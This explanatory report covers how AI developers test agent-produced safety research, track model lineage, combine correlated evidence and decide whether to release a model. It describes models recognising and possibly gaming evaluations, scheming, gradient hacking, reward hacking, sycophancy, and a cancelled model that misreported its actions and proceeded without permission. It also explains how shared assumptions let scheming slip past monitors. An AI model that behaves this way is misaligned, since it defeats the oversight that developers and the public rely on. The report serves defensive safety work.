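One method cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19. A developer who measured only reward hacking would have considered the method a great success. Compliance with harmful requests, which was not one of the four flaws, also rose in 489 of 494 runs, although it started near zero.

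Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already uniform. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. To find out which part of the method raised sycophancy, they also trained models on the models' own most likely answers, without choosing or revising them for consistency. Sycophancy did not rise, so the choosing or revising probably caused the increase.

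The researchers put the flaws in these models, and the increase in sycophancy mostly disappeared in models that had already learned to follow instructions. Earlier research found that consistency training reduced sycophancy in models that were not very sycophantic to begin with. The method's effect therefore depends on the model being trained. Chen and colleagues cite the study as a reason for having Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together.

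### Training with and without the output

Developers can find out what a research output does to a model by training two copies from the same snapshot, one with the output and one without, and comparing them. The copy without it should receive an equal amount of ordinary training, or the comparison will mix up the effect of the output with the effect of extra training.

Dubiński and colleagues used this design to test letter counting. One student improved from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on a skilled teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated questions. A second student, trained with the same settings on an ordinary model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6%. The improvement therefore came from the model that wrote the answers, not from the questions or the extra training.

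A single pair of copies is weak evidence because training involves chance. If the output has no effect, the probability that three copies trained with it all behave worse than three trained without it is 1 in 20. With two of each, it is 1 in 6. Nief and colleagues found that chance in generating the data mattered much more than chance in training. If an agent's output is a recipe for making data, the developer should generate a new dataset for each copy.

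The developer also needs to run enough test conversations. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad behaviour from 10% to 15%, it needs about 700 independent conversations with each copy. For a rise from 2% to 3%, it needs about 3,800.

Anthropic has run a paired test of this kind on a production model, Claude Opus 4.5, to check whether its written reasoning contained hidden information. According to the model's system card, staff trained one copy of the base model on reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on a paraphrase of that reasoning by an older Claude model. The two copies did almost equally well at mathematics, so the exact wording of the original apparently carried little hidden information that helped. Because of the resources the test required, staff ran it on a snapshot from before the end of training. Researchers could use the same design to compare models'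 behaviour instead of their mathematical performance.

The final comparison should use held-out tests that neither the agents nor the human researchers have seen, written by people who did not work from the agents' metric. The developer must also keep these tests out of the successor's training data.

Realistic tests are becoming more important because models are getting better at recognising artificial ones. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal activity, although the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest. Developers could base some tests on real requests, with private details removed.

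### Testing again later and at larger scale

Later training can undo an improvement. Leike says removing a dataset made Claude Opus 4.5 much less aware of being tested, but the system card reports more mixed results. Staff removed several kinds of training material that they suspected of increasing this awareness, and the model never trained on scenarios resembling Anthropic's tests for extreme misbehaviour. An early snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. But the rate rose during the rest of training and ended at about Sonnet 4.5's level.

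Anthropic suspects that another part of the training was partly responsible. That part taught the model to think about why a user is making a request, and one possible reason is to test the model. Anyone who tested only the early snapshot would have thought the problem was solved.

A model can mention tests often without behaving differently because of them. To check whether test awareness changed behaviour, staff suppressed the internal activity associated with it and repeated the safety tests. Misbehaviour rose slightly in a few tests, although suppressing unrelated activity sometimes had a similar effect. Anthropic judged that test awareness influenced behaviour less than it had in Sonnet 4.5, but noted that the two sets of experiments were not directly comparable. This may reconcile Leike's account with the system card.

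Developers should therefore repeat the main tests after each later stage of training and compare every snapshot with the earlier ones. When Anthropic checked Opus 4.5's dangerous-capability results, it looked for tests where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. Developers could use the same rule to find large drops in safety scores while filtering out most of the noise.

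Results can also change with model size. When Africa and Mani tried consistency training on models with 70 billion parameters, it increased reward hacking, which it had usually reduced in smaller models. They ran each of these experiments only once and call them exploratory, but they recommend testing at the size developers intend to release.

Increasing model size in steps limits the harm from such surprises and can reveal a trend. Suppose an output raises the rate of some bad behaviour by 0.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 0.6 points at 8 billion and 1.8 points at 32 billion. Each result would fall below a 2-point limit, but the increase triples at each step. The developer should find out why before trying the output on a larger model.

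### Failures too rare to see in testing

Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.5 system card that a model receives far fewer queries in testing than it will after release. A clean set of tests therefore says little about rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, the same limit that applies to a clean sample of transcripts. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The table shows how many failures could still occur each day if people use the model a million times a day.

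| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials show no failures | Failures per day in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

The developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to lower it to 1 in a million.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 300 scenarios ten times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing when a scenario repeats, they learn about as much as they would from 300 trials, so the limit is closer to 1 in 100. As with transcripts, the limit doubles if the judge recognises only half of all failures.

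The limit applies only to conditions like the ones in the tests. Suppose all 3,000 trials were short conversations, but 1% of real use consists of agents working for several days. At a million uses a day, that is 10,000 long tasks. If the model fails in 5% of them, there will be 500 failures a day that the tests could not have found.

Finding rare failures through random trials takes many trials. Testers can find some of them sooner by searching for conditions that cause them, as automated auditing does. If a model's lineage shows that it learned from a questionable dataset, testers can also focus on situations where that dataset would matter. Targeted searches are better at finding failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use, so developers also need random trials.

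### Keeping a lineage and a way back

A lineage is a record of which models and research outputs shaped which others. Developers need a record of this kind for each monitor, and a lineage extends it to every model. It also includes the evaluations and monitors that played a part, which model or person produced each item, and when that item entered training.

Suppose an agent running on Model 4 writes dataset D, and the developer uses it to train Model 5. Model 5 then writes dataset E, which the developer uses to train Model 6 and a new monitor. If D turns out to be flawed, deleting it does not remove its influence on E. The developer has to trace and retest everything that descends from D.

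Anthropic says that Opus 4.5's early training already included reasoning text from previous models. OpenAI was able to search GPT-5.5's training data for "goblin" and "gremlin", and found related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But if a trait is hidden in number sequences, there is no word to search for, and only the lineage would show which data came from an affected model. The lineage should include models that are still in training, so that the developer can decide whether to stop training before another generation learns the same flaw.

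To have a version of the model from before a flaw entered, the developer needs to save a snapshot before adding any high-stakes output, along with the data, code and settings needed to resume training from there. The previous released model should also remain ready for use, since retraining takes time.

Introducing a risky output late in training reduces how much training must be repeated to remove it. If training takes 100 days and developers find the flaw at the end, removing an output introduced on day 20 means repeating 80 days of training, compared with ten days for one introduced on day 90. Some outputs, such as rules for selecting pretraining text, have to be introduced early, so they deserve more testing on smaller models beforehand.

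A developer can sometimes hide a flaw without removing it. OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins, and published a command that removed the instruction for users who wanted them back. That was reasonable for a harmless habit, but with a flaw such as dishonesty about research results, a prompt would leave the cause in the model, and any data the model wrote without that prompt could pass the flaw on.

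## Combining the evidence into a decision

By the time a new model is ready, its developer may have audits, paired training runs, monitoring records and a large number of research papers, many of them written by agents. Someone has to weigh all this and decide whether the model is safe enough to use.

Bowkis and colleagues call that answer the overall safety assessment. It could be a formal argument, a risk report, a collection of experiments, or the judgement of one person or AI. A developer can even form it implicitly, for example by surveying its research staff. An error in one of the studies can make the assessment wrong, and so can misjudging how far the studies depend on one another, even when every study is sound.

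### Ten favourable studies

Suppose, with invented figures, that before seeing any evidence a developer puts the chance that its new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim) at 20%. The odds of scheming are then 1 to 4. Agents carry out ten studies, and all ten come out favourable. Each study had a 0.9 chance of doing so if the model is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is scheming. A favourable result is therefore three times as likely from a safe model, so each one divides the odds of scheming by three. Ten of them divide the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049:

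1/4 × 1/59,049 = 1/236,196

On this calculation, the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 240,000.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the studies' errors are independent. Suppose all ten rely on the assumption that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result for either kind of model, so the results can't distinguish the two kinds.

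A safe model then has the same chance of ten favourable results as before, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a scheming model, the chance is

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.035

The first term, for the case where the assumption holds, is tiny, and the second, for the case where it fails, is a tenth of the safe model's 35%. The ten studies together therefore divide the odds of scheming by only ten, from 1:4 to 1:40. This leaves about a 2.4% chance of scheming, more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

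| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 240,000 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 1 in 14 billion | 2.4% |

After about five studies, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model is scheming and the assumption is false. More studies of the same kind can't reduce that risk, because they would come out favourable in that case too. Ten favourable results slightly raise the chance that the assumption is false, from 10% to about 12%, because a false assumption is one way for a scheming model to pass every test.

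The answer now depends mostly on the 10% chance that the assumption is false, which is a guess. The ten studies would reduce the risk to about 0.25% if that chance were 1%, but only to about 7% if it were 30%. Real assumptions are also often partly true, in which case the studies would keep some of their value.

A safe model would pass all ten studies only 35% of the time, so a perfect set of results is also a reason to check the research record for studies that the agents left out.

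### Where shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlated uncertainty. Research agents share weights, architecture, training data and training pressures, so agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases. The research process adds shared assumptions, methods and concepts. In their example, ten papers all rely on the persona selection model, the theory that a trained model acts out one of the characters it learned in pretraining. If that theory is the wrong way to understand agents, the error undermines all ten papers.

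Evidence from practice already casts doubt on the assumption in the worked example. In March 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*, Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being evaluated in 33% of its reasoning in one version of a test for deliberate underperformance. Later Claude models have also recognised tests. If a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the results of every behavioural test could be misleading at once, including those run by separate teams.

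Weak methods can also spread through a field. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that many scheming evaluations relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. The institute partly objected that people had exaggerated what these tests showed, so shared errors can also make models look more dangerous than they are. For a decision about release, errors that make a model look safer than it is are worse.

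Some dependence between papers is easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal activity. Other kinds are harder to find, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of the three records are independent, but together they determine the third. A reviewer with 100 papers would have 4,950 pairs to compare and 161,700 groups of three.

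Dependence can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that the next model learns to influence how training changes it, which they call gradient hacking. All the papers that had ruled this out would then be wrong at once, even though they might have been reasonable evidence about the previous model.

### Reducing the dependence

One proposed remedy is to map the dependence in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each assumption and each study is a point, and arrows with probabilities show how one affects another. A network for the worked example would have an arrow from the shared assumption to each of the ten studies, and would give the answer of 2.4%. Bowkis and colleagues trace this use of belief networks to a 2020 proposal for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A network can include only the dependence that somebody has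 noticed, and people still have to supply the probabilities.

Another approach is to rely on fewer studies. An agent could pick the most important papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an agent periodically runs a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Researchers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. People could check these few studies much more closely. But if the original papers share a mistaken assumption, new studies that predict their conclusions well may repeat it, so at least one new study should test that assumption directly.

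Deliberately using different methods would also reduce the risk, though Bowkis and colleagues do not propose it. If five of the ten studies depended on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, ten favourable results would reduce the risk to about 0.3% instead of 2.4%. A developer that already has ten similar studies could add one that does not rely on their assumption. If that study is as accurate as the others and comes out favourable, the risk falls to about 0.8%. An equally accurate study that tests the assumption would have almost the same effect. Finding methods with independent assumptions is difficult, since a behavioural test and a test of internal activity may both rely on the same dataset of honest and dishonest answers.

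The evidence for these remedies is limited. Pooling reviews from several models caught more planted errors than using one model's review, and methods that agents tuned on several benchmarks transferred better than methods tuned on one, but these tests covered only parts of the process. Bowkis and colleagues present belief networks and compactification as research ideas and report no trial of either on an overall safety assessment. They suggest measuring how well agents predict correlated events, which would directly show whether agents can combine this kind of evidence. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them. The hidden error could be an assumption that all the papers share.

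### Safety cases and risk reports

Developers have started to put their evidence into formal documents such as safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* come from safety-critical industries. A safety case shows which evidence supports each claim, so readers can find a shared assumption more easily than they could in separate results.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement-learning training. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether the plan would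 be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

By November OpenAI had gone somewhat further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced and says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, so it is unclear which decisions must go to either body.

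OpenAI's formal rules provide uneven coverage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement one of the capabilities the company tracks and required safeguards during development for models at its highest level, Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and only in some cases to models the company uses internally. Most automated safety research happens internally, often before release.

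In early December, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring all developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how to enforce this. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the models.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is its risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, and outsiders have reviewed several of them. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR's view of one report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. If a reviewer accepts a conclusion but not the method behind it, the decision depends largely on the reviewer's own judgement, so the reviewer should state the evidence for that judgement separately.

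A risk report also does not commit Anthropic to stop. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

Even without such a commitment, tests can still prevent a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. The tests were able to detect those failures, but a developer gets no such warning from a favourable result that rests on a false assumption.

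### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An outside evaluator may question assumptions that a developer's own staff take for granted. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October 2026. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto what METR publishes, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

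METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but they receive less information. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

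According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can fail, for example because a model pretends to be aligned. The access includes information about how Anthropic trained its models and how its safeguards work. An evaluator would need this information to trace the influence of a research output.

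Omitting the architecture is more serious than it may appear, because every study of a model involves the same architecture. If the design lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down, all the studies that rely on written reasoning become weaker. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but aims to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

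Independence is another concern because the companies choose their own evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He sells security services, but his point about volume is stronger when agents write much of what the evaluators have to read.

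Anthropic also redacted METR's separate November report on the pace of Anthropic's research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement of how it fits together.

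None of these arrangements appears to require a separate review of safety research produced by AI. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that both agents and people check all training data, regardless of its source. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes a policy proposal in which the company suggests that international standards could cover human oversight of automated research, but such standards would not automatically make reviews or approval mandatory. Anthropic exempts safety research from the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can do capability research. METR's team could examine automated safety research as part of its wider work, but its six members would have to choose it over everything else they could examine.

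### A rule for deciding

To fill this gap, a developer could start by setting a limit on the risk of scheming before the studies begin, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. A simple limit is the gain from using the model divided by the loss if it is scheming. If the gain is 20 units and the loss would be 1,000, the risk must be below 2%. In the worked example, ten studies with a shared assumption leave the risk at 2.4%, which is too high, but one favourable study by a different method would lower it to 0.8%.

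If the possible loss were 100,000 units, the limit would be 0.02%. Unless the developer were more than 99.9% sure of the shared assumption, no number of studies that depend on it would be enough. That much confidence is rarely justified for an assumption about a new and more capable model.

The same rule can apply to a dataset, metric or monitor that the developer wants to use to build the next model. In that case, the risk is the chance of a material error, and the loss includes the damage to later models.

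| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Use | The risk is below the limit after allowing for shared assumptions. At least one important line of evidence does not depend on the main assumption. The research record is complete, and the developer can return to an earlier version. |
| Limited trial | The risk is too high for full use, but the remaining doubts concern failures that would show during a trial and do little harm there. People or independent monitors review everything, and the developer can end the trial at once. |
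| Stop | An unfavourable result has no tested explanation, important records are missing, or a failure could do serious harm that nobody can undo and the evidence against it all depends on one assumption. |

OpenAI has already run a limited trial of this kind. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes restricted, monitored internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The trial revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. Staff paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and replayed some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

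A trial also limits the possible loss. If it reduces that loss from 1,000 units to 100, a 2.4% risk has an expected loss of 2.4 units, and the trial is worth running if the developer expects what it learns to be worth more than that. However, a trial is a behavioural test, and a scheming model might behave well until it has wider access. A successful trial is therefore better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about hidden aims.

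Stopping has to be technically possible as well as permitted. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has built a control system that can halt further model output in a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. Stopping the use of a dataset takes longer, because a model may already have learned from it.

A named person who did not lead the research, and whose job does not depend on the release date, should sign the decision. The signed assessment should include a short list of the shared assumptions, the chance that each is false, and the result that would change the decision. For outputs that will shape the next model, a second person should confirm that some of the evidence comes from a source other than agents and monitors with the same training. Agents can draft the assessment but should not sign it. If an outside evaluator disagrees, the board should receive the objection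 with the assessment.

Delay is expensive, though the published examples are pauses much larger than holding back a single research output. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was also holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment, among other things. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring added about 20% to the inference computing it covered. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

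OpenAI complains that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, which is one reason the company gives for wanting them. Without them, a developer can still compare what it would lose by waiting with what it expects to learn.

In the worked example, the study by a different method has about an 89% chance of coming out favourable. If it does, the developer could use the model for an average net gain of about 12 units, which is the 20 units from use minus an expected loss of about 8. After an unfavourable result, the developer would not use the model. The study is worth about 10 units (0.89 × 12), so if each week of delay loses one unit, the developer should be willing to wait up to ten weeks. An eleventh study of the old kind would not be worth waiting for, because it would leave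 the risk at 2.4%, still above the limit.
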